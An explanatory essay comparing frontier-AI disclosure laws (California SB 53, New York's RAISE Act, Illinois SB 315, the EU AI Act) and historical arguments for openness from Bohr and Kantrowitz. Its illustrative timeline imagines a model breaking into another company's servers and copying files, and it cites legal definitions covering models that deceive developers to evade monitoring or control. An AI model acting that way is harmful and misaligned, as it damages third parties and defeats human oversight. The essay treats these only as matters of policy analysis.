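# Public disclosure laws for frontier AI and nanotechnology research: openness against restriction

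## What disclosure and restriction mean for AI and nanotechnology

A disclosure mandate is a legal duty to reveal specified information to the public or to an authority. Drug companies and chemical makers have had such duties for years. More recently, California, New York and the European Union have adopted them for developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. (Several US state laws set the threshold at models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.) Restriction, by contrast, is any rule or practice that withholds knowledge, materials or access to a capability from some people, such as a government classifying a weapon design or a company keeping its training methods secret.

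People disagree about how much the law should force the makers of powerful technologies to disclose, and about whether some of what they know should stay secret. Nuclear physicists, cryptographers and biologists had versions of this argument long before AI developers did. Much of the confusion arises because people use the word "openness" for different things. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called openness "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees", and treated openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate questions. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals was plausibly good, but that openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could make a race between developers closer. A person can consistently favour one kind of openness and oppose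 another, whether or not they accept Bostrom's judgments.

### What a developer can disclose

For the purposes of law, five objects of disclosure are worth keeping apart.

| What the developer discloses | Example from AI | Example from nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| That a capability exists | A model can find unknown flaws in widely used software | A laboratory has a machine that assembles molecules to order |
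| Evidence about safety | Results of tests for help with biological weapons | Toxicity tests on inhaled carbon nanotubes |
| How the developer achieved it | Training data, code and method | The production process |
| The artefact itself | The model's weights | Samples or complete designs |
| Harm it has caused | A model's break-in at another company | Illness among factory workers |

AI developers already disclose what a model can do while withholding the model or the details of how it was built. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covered the model's capabilities, limitations and safety properties but withheld its size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. Anthropic went further with its Mythos model. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that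 the company published detailed benchmark results and reported a large jump in the model's hacking ability before releasing the model, so outsiders learned of the capability without getting access to it.

Conversely, a developer can release the artefact and disclose little else. Open weights means publishing a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, so that anyone can run or change it. Open source, under the usual definition, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, also requires sufficiently detailed information about the training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models with disclosed training data accounted for over 79% of downloads of open models in 2022, but only 39% by 2025.

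An open artefact does not guarantee openness about safety either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that people often conflate openness with transparency, though it adds that developers of open-weight models had been more transparent on average. Those developers vary widely. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on how much they reveal about their models, placed Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, arguably the three most prominent open developers that year, in the bottom half. Some companies that keep their weights closed scored highly.

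Because different kinds of information about a model can be disclosed separately, a law can require developers to publish some and forbid them to publish others. Suppose tests show that a model can give a novice practical help in making a nerve agent. A statute could require the developer to announce that fact and publish a summary of the tests, but make it an offence to publish the synthesis steps that the model produced. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, comes close to this. It requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model. It also bars the state's emergency office from including in its annual report anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. That bar applies only to the state, and the redaction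 clause lets developers remove such details from what they publish but does not require them to.

Under these laws, a safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A transparency report is the developer's description of a new model and its risk assessment, published with the model. A critical safety incident is an event, defined by statute, that a frontier developer must report to the authorities. In California, these include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury.

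### Who learns of it, and when

Tiered disclosure gives the public, regulators and vetted experts different amounts of information about the same work. California's public records law, for example, exempts the incident reports the state receives, so a journalist cannot simply request them. Charnock and colleagues describe a case of disclosure to vetted experts, in which Anthropic shared internal materials with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and answered METR's written and spoken questions about the risks of Anthropic's models.

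The timing of disclosure matters as much as its audience. A duty to disclose can begin when a developer reaches a capability, starts using the system internally, or releases it. The gaps between these moments may not matter much for an ordinary product, but they can be long for AI. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and refinement between finishing GPT-4 and releasing it. A rule that begins at release would not cover those months, or apply at all to a company that never releases a model.

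Many writers on the subject worry about the use of unreleased models because a developer can use a model to help build its successor. Earlier papers defined internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that built it. Charnock and colleagues reject that definition. They define internal deployment as using a model for privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core infrastructure, whether or not customers can also use it. They point out that under the older definition, a model no longer counts as internally deployed once it goes on sale, even though the company's engineers may still use it to write the training code for the next one. For this concern, internal deployment is better defined as a developer's own use of a model, even after its release.

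*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 20 researchers, half of whom expected AI companies to keep models capable of AI research internal. Only 20% expected public deployment. These are predictions from a small group, and some participants pointed to pressures in the other direction, including the money to be made from selling such models, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. Another possibility raised in the interviews is that companies might sell weaker versions and keep the full capability for themselves. A report on the released model could then be accurate while describing something less capable than what the company was running internally.

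### Dual-use research and information hazards

The case for restriction rests on two further ideas, dual-use research and information hazards. Dual-use research produces results that can be used for good or harm. For example, a study of the mutations that let a bird flu virus spread between mammals could help people develop a vaccine or a weapon. An information hazard is a risk created by spreading true information. The flu study is hazardous because its findings are correct, so better peer review would increase the hazard.

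The size of an information hazard depends on what people can already find out. California's statute accounts for this by excluding from its definition of catastrophic risk any information a model produces that the public can get in substantially similar form from another source, such as a textbook.

The concept of dual use fits AI rather awkwardly. In biology, one can at least try to identify the dangerous experiments. Bostrom observed that openness in AI might similarly allow exceptions for particular applications, and that he had heard nobody call for open-sourcing the code of autonomous weapons. But he pointed out that successful basic AI research mostly produces general learning methods, which work across a very wide range of tasks. A censor may not find a dangerous passage to remove from a paper on training methods, because the same technique improves a model's performance in both chemistry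 and customer service.

### The two senses of nanotechnology

Nanotechnology takes its name from the nanometre, a billionth of a metre, or the length of roughly three to twenty atoms. The word covers two kinds of work that have little in common where disclosure is concerned.

Nanotechnology originally meant molecular manufacturing, the proposed building of products atom by atom with programmable machines. People often trace the idea to a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman, who argued that there was "plenty of room at the bottom", and the engineer K. Eric Drexler developed it into a full proposal in the 1980s. Nobody has built such a machine. Scientists can move single atoms, but that is a very long way from manufacturing finished goods. Ouellette (2015), in *Economic Growth and Breakthrough Innovations*, recounts how Don Eigler of IBM used a scanning tunnelling microscope in 1989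 to arrange xenon atoms into the company's initials.

The other sense of nanotechnology is the commercial one. An engineered nanomaterial is a material made with structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, a scale at which familiar substances can behave differently. By most accounts, the first consumer products used nanoscale additives to improve goods such as tennis rackets, eyeglasses and sunscreen. Ouellette adds that fullerenes, soccer-ball-shaped molecules of carbon, went into cosmetics and badminton rackets, and that by 2013 a few hundred nano-related medical therapies had won approval or entered clinical trials in the United States. She also reports that no uniform international standard exists for classifying nanotechnology, and that outsiders often find it hard to verify which technology a product contains. This is a nuisance for economists but a serious problem for anyone drafting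 a nanomaterial register, because firms must be able to classify a material before they can report it.

Nanomaterials and molecular manufacturing call for different laws. A nanomaterial is a substance that can be tested, with a seller and a date of sale, so a disclosure duty can begin at release and mainly cover safety evidence and harm. Molecular manufacturing has none of these. If someone did build a general-purpose molecular assembler, the most important fact to disclose would be its existence, and a duty that began at the first sale might come much too late. Frontier AI falls somewhere between the two because it has products and customers, as nanomaterials do, but its developers may have a powerful capability for months before anyone can buy it.

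### How AI developers came to publish less

Disclosure laws for AI would have seemed odd ten years ago, when leading developers published much of their work voluntarily. Bostrom described researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presenting their latest results at conferences and posting them online, sometimes with the code. The companies allowed this partly to hire better people, because able young researchers wanted to show their skill to peers and future employers. OpenAI (2015) made openness a principle, promising in its founding announcement that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" and that it would share any patents with the world.

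The promise weakened in stages. In a later charter, OpenAI said it still published most of its AI research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that from GPT-3 onward, OpenAI and much of the industry kept model weights closed and training procedures secret. With GPT-4, OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as its reasons for not disclosing its methods.

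Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is withholding a training method to protect the public or to protect its lead, because it publishes nothing in either case. The limited evidence suggests that commercial motives explain much of the secrecy. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, dated the shift to secrecy to the release of ChatGPT, after which top AI firms asked employees to keep their achievements secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers. He reported that Anthropic remained committed to publishing all its safety research but held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons.

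Google DeepMind followed a similar course, if former employees are right. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that they told the Financial Times the company held back research showing weaker performance by Google's own models, as well as research exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. Withholding the research on OpenAI is curious, since a purely self-interested firm might have been glad to publish it. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind, in response, acknowledged a change in its policy but said it still shares a lot of research with academics.

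Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a hand-picked list of notable models that the research group Epoch AI maintains. In 2020 about as many of those models came with open-source training code as came without any. In 2025 developers released 80 of 95 without training code and only 4 with open-source code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their largest models. Stanford HAI also reports the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a broader measure of transparency, which rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025.

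The companies still publish safety research. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted 383 papers on safety and reliability from five leading AI companies between January 2020 and March 2025. They are troubled by the choice of topics. Corporate research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before deployment, and only 4% of corporate papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial uses. Only the companies hold the logs of how people use their models, the internal incident reports and the full results of internal evaluations. Of the five objects, outsiders get some evidence about safety, less and less about method, and very little about harm.

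### Four positions on what the law should do

Advocates of mandatory public disclosure want the law to make developers tell everyone what they have achieved, so that the public and rival developers do not have to guess about technologies that will affect them. Advocates of restriction argue that some knowledge and capabilities are so dangerous that the law should keep them from circulating generally, even if this harms science. A third group would let developers decide, arguing that they understand their own work best and that a badly drafted mandate could expose secrets or slow useful research. Supporters of tiered disclosure want the law to vary the detail by audience, with summaries for the public and sensitive details for regulators and trusted third parties. Charnock and colleagues propose this approach for internal deployment.

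## What AI disclosure laws require

Three American states and the European Union have laws that make developers of the most capable AI models disclose how they handle catastrophic risk. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. She also negotiated an amendment with lawmakers and signed it in March 2026, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

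The three state laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, which also reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as a de facto national standard. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says they appear to be "an intentionally coordinated set". The differences are small, but a few affect what the public learns.

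### Who has to disclose

In all three states, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Most of the duties fall on large developers. A smaller frontier developer must publish a few basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These duties are weaker than they appear because the clauses that set the main civil penalties refer only to large developers.

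The laws also cover a narrow range of risks. GovBuddy's *SB 53*, whose text the other two states follow, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. Under these definitions, a company would not have to report that its new model could do the work of most accountants, even though that would be a major advance.

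The EU AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and it has no revenue test. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that explains the Act's duties in more detail. A company that declines to sign the Code, as Meta did, must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

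| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| Main duties fall on | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
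| Published | Safety framework; transparency report at release | Same, plus a list of registered developers | Same as New York, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; summaries of framework and model report where systemic risk makes them necessary |
| Sent only to an authority | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments; incident reports | Same as California | Same as California | Full framework and model report; incident reports; technical documentation on request |
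| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | Same as California | Same as California | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards |
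| Audit | None | None | Yearly, by an independent third party | No yearly compliance audit; outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. Under the European formula, a company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. In each of the three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties.

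### What gets published

The first public document is the safety framework. A large developer must explain how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it manages the risks of using models internally. It must publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification. New York requires the company to describe "in detail" how it handles these matters, while California and Illinois require it only to describe how it "approaches" them.

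A framework describes procedures, so it can set out what a company would do if a model passed a certain threshold without revealing that one already has. The statutes require large developers to follow their own frameworks, which makes once-voluntary promises enforceable. A company could still write a vague framework, or change it and publish the reasons afterwards.

The second document, the transparency report, is the only one about a specific model that the state laws require a developer to publish at release. Every frontier developer must give the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and similar facts, most of which would appear on a product page anyway. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

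The European rules give the public more information about training data than the three state laws do, and possibly less about risk. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The three state laws have no such rule, although a separate California law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data. Under the Code, signatories send their full risk framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, a branch of the Commission. They publish summarised versions only if and insofar as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and a company may well decide that it isn't necessary.

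### What developers can leave out

The three states use almost the same redaction clause. A developer may remove what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

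No official has to approve a redaction in advance. An attorney general who thought a company had redacted too much could sue over the non-compliant document, and the unredacted original the company kept would presumably be the main evidence. But the published version may contain too little information for the attorney general to suspect a problem.

The redaction clause may matter less than the word "summaries". The statutes set no minimum length or level of detail, so a developer can condense 200 pages of test results into two paragraphs and leave out the most worrying experiment. As long as the result still counts as a summary, the omission isn't a redaction and the developer doesn't have to justify it. Illinois requires the summaries to be machine-readable, which should make them easier to compare but won't make them more detailed.

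Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an outside audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. But the developer can require the auditor to read the materials on company premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying.

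Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. They can request access to the report, but the same redaction rules apply, so the auditor may be the only outsider with a right to see everything. The audit tests only whether the company complied with the statute and followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

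The start date for transparency reports under the Illinois law is somewhat unclear. The framework and audit clauses take effect on 1 January 2028. The clause on transparency reports has no date of its own, which suggests that it takes effect with the rest of the Act a year earlier. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, instead dates transparency reporting from 2028. The later date makes some practical sense, because a large developer's report must summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois won't require until then. Large developers will already owe the same report to California, so the date will probably make little difference.

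### One model from training to release

Suppose a large company starts training a new model in January 2028, when all of these laws will apply in full. The company operates in all three states and plans to sell the model in Europe.

In January the public can read the company's framework, but no state law requires the company to announce the training run. The EU's AI Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model meets the systemic-risk threshold, or once the provider knows that it will. The Commission must also publish a list of these models, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Act doesn't require the list to describe what a model can do, even if the model is listed before its release.

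In March the company's engineers begin using the model to write code for its successor. The company's framework must explain how it reviews the risks before using a model extensively in this way. The company then sends each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. California lets the company choose another reasonable schedule and inform the state, while New York and Illinois must agree to the change. All three states exempt these summaries from their public records laws, so the public does not see them.

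In April the engineers discover that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. None of the state laws sets a deadline triggered by such a discovery. If the company reassesses the catastrophic risk, the new assessment should appear in its next summary to the states, perhaps two or three months later, but the public is still told nothing.

In May the model breaks into another company's servers and copies some files. Nobody is hurt, and the losses come to a few million dollars. This probably isn't a critical safety incident under the state laws, though most people would call it serious. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it causes more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Even theft of the model's weights would count only if it resulted in death or injury.

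The fourth category might apply, which covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. If the model had done this during the break-in, the company would have to inform New York and Illinois within 72 hours and California within 15 days. The public might eventually find the event in a state's annual report, but only in anonymised and aggregated form. The European Code would be stricter with any model it covered, because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, whether or not anyone is injured, though that report also goes to the AI Office.

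In June the company gives outside evaluators access to the model. The state laws don't count this as deployment because they exclude access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model. Illinois also excludes access given mainly for research. The company doesn't have to publish anything yet, even though the evaluators may learn a great deal.

In August the company sells access to a dozen selected customers. This counts as deployment because the laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, and don't require a general release. The company must publish its transparency report before or at the time of the sale. This is the first time state law entitles the public to information about this particular model, five months after the engineers began using it and four months after they discovered what it could do.

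When the company makes the model available to everyone in October, it must report again only if it has substantially modified the model. Readers in Illinois and elsewhere may later be able to read a redacted audit covering the period online.

### Advances that a company has not released

None of the three state laws requires a developer to tell the public about an advance it hasn't released. If the company in the example had cancelled the August sale and kept the model for itself, it would never have had to publish a transparency report, though the states would have continued to receive summaries in confidence.

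California's legislature considered a stronger rule. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) lists a part headed "Internal use assessment publication" in the August 2025 version of SB 53. Amendments then replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm.

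In the final statute, the legislature justified the secrecy by finding that incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a reasonable argument for withholding details, but it doesn't explain why the public couldn't receive a short notice that a dangerous capability exists, with the details removed, as the law already permits for released models.

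A few provisions indirectly cover unreleased models. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to any frontier model, released or not. A company would therefore be taking a legal risk if it announced that it had no model capable of helping with biological weapons while knowing that it did, but it could safely decline to comment. A company could also promise in its framework to announce certain internal capabilities, and it would then have to do so until it changed the framework.

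California and Illinois protect employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report serious dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. These protections don't cover disclosures to journalists, and both states keep the reports out of public records. New York's act has no whistleblower section of its own.

Only one provision in the three laws could expand public disclosure duties without a new vote of the legislature. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and allows it to consider additional "reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. The office might use this power to require public notice of a major internal capability. A developer would probably challenge such a rule in court, arguing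 that the legislature deliberately made internal-use assessments confidential.

European law has much the same result through different rules. The Act's duties apply to providers who place models on the EU market. Its recitals, which guide interpretation, exclude a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, provided those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes the training code for a commercial successor is arguably essential to a product. Even if a court agreed, the full model report would go to the AI Office, and the public would get at most a summary.

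One possibility that came up in the interviews with AI researchers is that a company could keep its strongest model to itself and sell a weaker version. If it trained a smaller model for sale on the stronger model's outputs, and that training took fewer than 10^26 operations, it might not have to produce a transparency report for the smaller model, although it's debatable whether the computation spent on the larger model should count.

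### The federal position

The state laws may not last in their present form, because Congress can override them, which lawyers call preemption. A federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more, or a floor, which allows stricter state laws. A federal ceiling on disclosure requirements could end Illinois' audits and prevent future state experiments with public notice of internal advances.

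Earlier attempts to broadly override state AI laws failed in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had "onerous" AI laws.

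An executive order can't repeal a state statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has made this argument against each of the administration's moves. The administration can still discourage legislators from passing a law. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state's Senate majority leader that the bill was "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate.

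The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which applies to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. A draft they released in June would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze.

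As introduced, the FRONTIER Act came close to setting a ceiling on state rules for AI developers. Section 9(b), as Broadband Breakfast quotes it, would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" for developers on disclosing risks, hiring outside auditors or reporting incidents. These are the main subjects of the state laws described above. States could still apply their general laws, regulate the businesses that use AI, protect minors and set terms for their own purchases.

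On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would change the clause to override state laws weaker than the federal one but leave more protective ones in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, so outsiders could not check how it would work.

The phrase "more protective" could be especially hard to apply to disclosure laws. An annual audit is plainly an extra safeguard. But if a state required developers to publish detailed results from testing whether their models could help with biological weapons, supporters would call the law more protective because the public could hold companies to account, while opponents would call it less protective because the results might help someone build a weapon. A court would have to settle much of the argument over openness before deciding whether the state law survived.

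The states have partly prepared for a federal law. California and New York allow their agencies to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule if it is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. Illinois has a similar arrangement, but only for a federal regime that also requires independent audits. By its own terms, SB 53 also doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a very different one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November elections. Industry groups that wanted a single national set of rules will face a House majority that is probably more sympathetic to Trahan's floor than to the original clause.

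Passing a bill will still require Republican votes. Senate Democrats are four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan support for mandatory risk frameworks for frontier developers, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government. Democrats also haven't settled who would write the bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI as of October, and some incoming committee leaders are reportedly lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions.

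Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, six more than before, and full control of six more state governments. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among those built around published safety frameworks. If those states copy the existing laws, more recipients will get the same confidential summaries, but the public will still have to wait for a release.

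## The case for requiring public disclosure of advances

Under the laws described above, the public may wait months to learn of a dangerous capability, and may never learn of one that a company keeps to itself. Advocates of mandatory public disclosure think developers should have to announce such a capability when they reach it. The physicist Niels Bohr made a version of this argument about atomic weapons in the 1940s, and another physicist, Arthur Kantrowitz, extended it to AI and nanotechnology in 1989.

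### Bohr's open world

Bohr learned about the British and American atomic bomb project after escaping from occupied Denmark in autumn 1943. He soon came to think that secrecy about the bomb would be dangerous after the war. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) quotes a memorandum he wrote for President Roosevelt in July 1944. In it he warned that "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage from the weapon unless countries agreed on how to control it.

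He thought countries would compete to build the bomb if each feared that the others were preparing in secret, and that only openness could remove that fear. In a second memorandum, from March 1945, he called for universal access to scientific discoveries and international control of every major technical enterprise, industrial or military. He expected inspection to work because making the bomb's active materials requires distinctive industrial work. According to the University of Copenhagen's *OW25 Abstracts Version 2.0*, from a 2025 conference on the letter, his ideas came partly from his experience of science, where even competitive researchers had found openness the most efficient way to progress.

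Bohr failed to persuade either Roosevelt or Churchill. Unlike the disclosure laws that people now want for AI, his proposal called for mutual openness between countries, backed by inspection. A law that binds only American developers offers none of the reassurance about foreign rivals that he wanted.

### Kantrowitz's weapon of openness

Kantrowitz (1989), who had worked on the nose cones of nuclear missiles, thought a democracy would gain from openness even if its rivals stayed secretive. His essay *The Weapon of Openness*, written for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with molecular manufacturing, defined openness as public access to the information needed for public decisions. He accepted that openness also helps adversaries, but argued that an open society gains more than they do. His argument covered only secrecy about technology during a long peacetime rivalry, and he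 thought secrets like the positions of submarines were perfectly justified.

Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Kantrowitz thought science progresses when people try out ideas and eliminate errors. People can correct ordinary errors without embarrassing anyone important, but some errors are "cherished", because powerful people want to keep them for reasons of prestige, politics or money. A critic in open science can attack a cherished error in a journal or at a conference, while a critic in a secret project usually has to win a political fight against the people whose error it is. Kantrowitz expected this difference to matter much more for projects that depend on real invention than for small, planned improvements.

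Suppose the head of research at an AI company has staked his reputation on a method for catching models that deceive their users, and a junior employee finds that it misses half the cases. The employee may struggle to be heard. If the company had to publish its evidence for the method, an outside researcher might find the same flaw and could report it without anyone's permission.

The second step in the argument is that secrecy protects waste and corruption. In 1982 President Reagan signed an order that forbade officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or embarrassment. Kantrowitz read this list as a summary of how people abuse secrecy, and said the order amounted to telling criminals not to conceal their crimes. He also worried about less blatant abuses. The leaders of a big federal project need political allies, and a technical decision can determine whether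 money goes to Ohio or Texas, so they may choose a worse design to please an ally. If the project is unclassified, outside scientists can object.

Third, Kantrowitz thought the damage grows with time, because people who see colleagues abuse secrecy and get away with it start doing the same. A new organisation whose staff bring good habits from elsewhere can therefore do well in secret for a while. This was how he explained the success of secret science in the Second World War, and why he thought secrecy could work in a short emergency. He was convinced that the results would have been quite different if the United States had entered the war with a long-established secrecy system, but he offered no evidence for this.

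Kantrowitz proposed funding open research and keeping it separate from secret work on the same subject. His main example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. Whether the shield would work depended largely on whether it could tell warheads from decoys, but research on such countermeasures was classified. The public therefore heard conflicting accounts from rival authorities, based on evidence that outsiders could not check. Kantrowitz wanted to keep actual decoy designs secret while paying academics to study the underlying science in the open. Critics would have a conclusive case if the academics found a countermeasure that defeated the shield, and supporters would have a stronger one if they kept failing to find it.

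Kantrowitz also argued for this idea using an example from cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, had objected that a handful of mathematicians publishing openly might show other countries that their own codes were insecure. He pointed out that this objection assumes a small open group can find things that a foreign government's best secret effort would miss. If so, the group could presumably also find things the NSA had missed.

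Kantrowitz ended by naming AI, genetic engineering and nanotechnology as fields with possible military uses comparable in impact to nuclear weapons. He said people would need "much more openness" to live with them. But his proposed programmes would not have revealed anything the government had decided in secret, and he didn't call for a law forcing secret projects to publish. His approach works only if outsiders can do the research themselves. A mathematician could do so with little more than paper, but a university can't find out what an unreleased AI model can do without access to it. His reasoning therefore supports a disclosure mandate more strongly in frontier AI than in the fields he knew best.

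### Whether secrecy must get worse

Kantrowitz's main evidence was that technology had developed fastest during the industrial revolution in Western Europe and America, which were also the most open societies of the time. This is a correlation among a few countries that differed in many other ways, including their markets and their access to coal. He knew the case was unfinished, and said in *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness*, a Reason profile from the same year, that he hoped to study the history of secrecy to strengthen his argument.

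Modest evidence supports his claim that open technical argument reduces division. The profile describes a public proceeding at Dartmouth College in May 1985, where four scientists, including a well-known critic of the missile shield, examined the shield's technical basis. They found extensive agreement and narrowed their remaining disputes to specific questions. This was a single event with four participants, and it did not settle whether the country should build the shield.

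Critics of the essay have concentrated on the third step. They accept that secrecy does harm, including the harms Kantrowitz described, but doubt that the harm must grow. If secret organisations inevitably decay, a government that keeps its research secret will eventually regret it. But if the harm stays roughly constant, the government might reasonably accept it for decades to keep a weapon design from its enemies.

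The NSA and the large defence contractors have done secret technical work for generations without obvious decay, and it's hard to show that they were much worse at it in the 1980s than in the 1950s. The NSA also seems to have known about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, years before academics published it. Kantrowitz's exception for short emergencies covers the Manhattan Project but not this discovery, which came from an agency that had long been secret. The comparison is murky because budgets grew over the same period, which may have hidden a decline, and because secret organisations can conceal their failures. Still, Kantrowitz claimed that secret work gets steadily worse, so the burden of proof is on him, and I don't think he met it.

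Private companies pose another problem for the theory, since they routinely develop products in secret and many do it very well. Kantrowitz partly anticipated this when he expressed doubt about operations subject neither to public scrutiny nor to "free marketplace control". A company that clings to a mistaken idea of what its customers want will eventually lose money, even if nobody outside sees its research.

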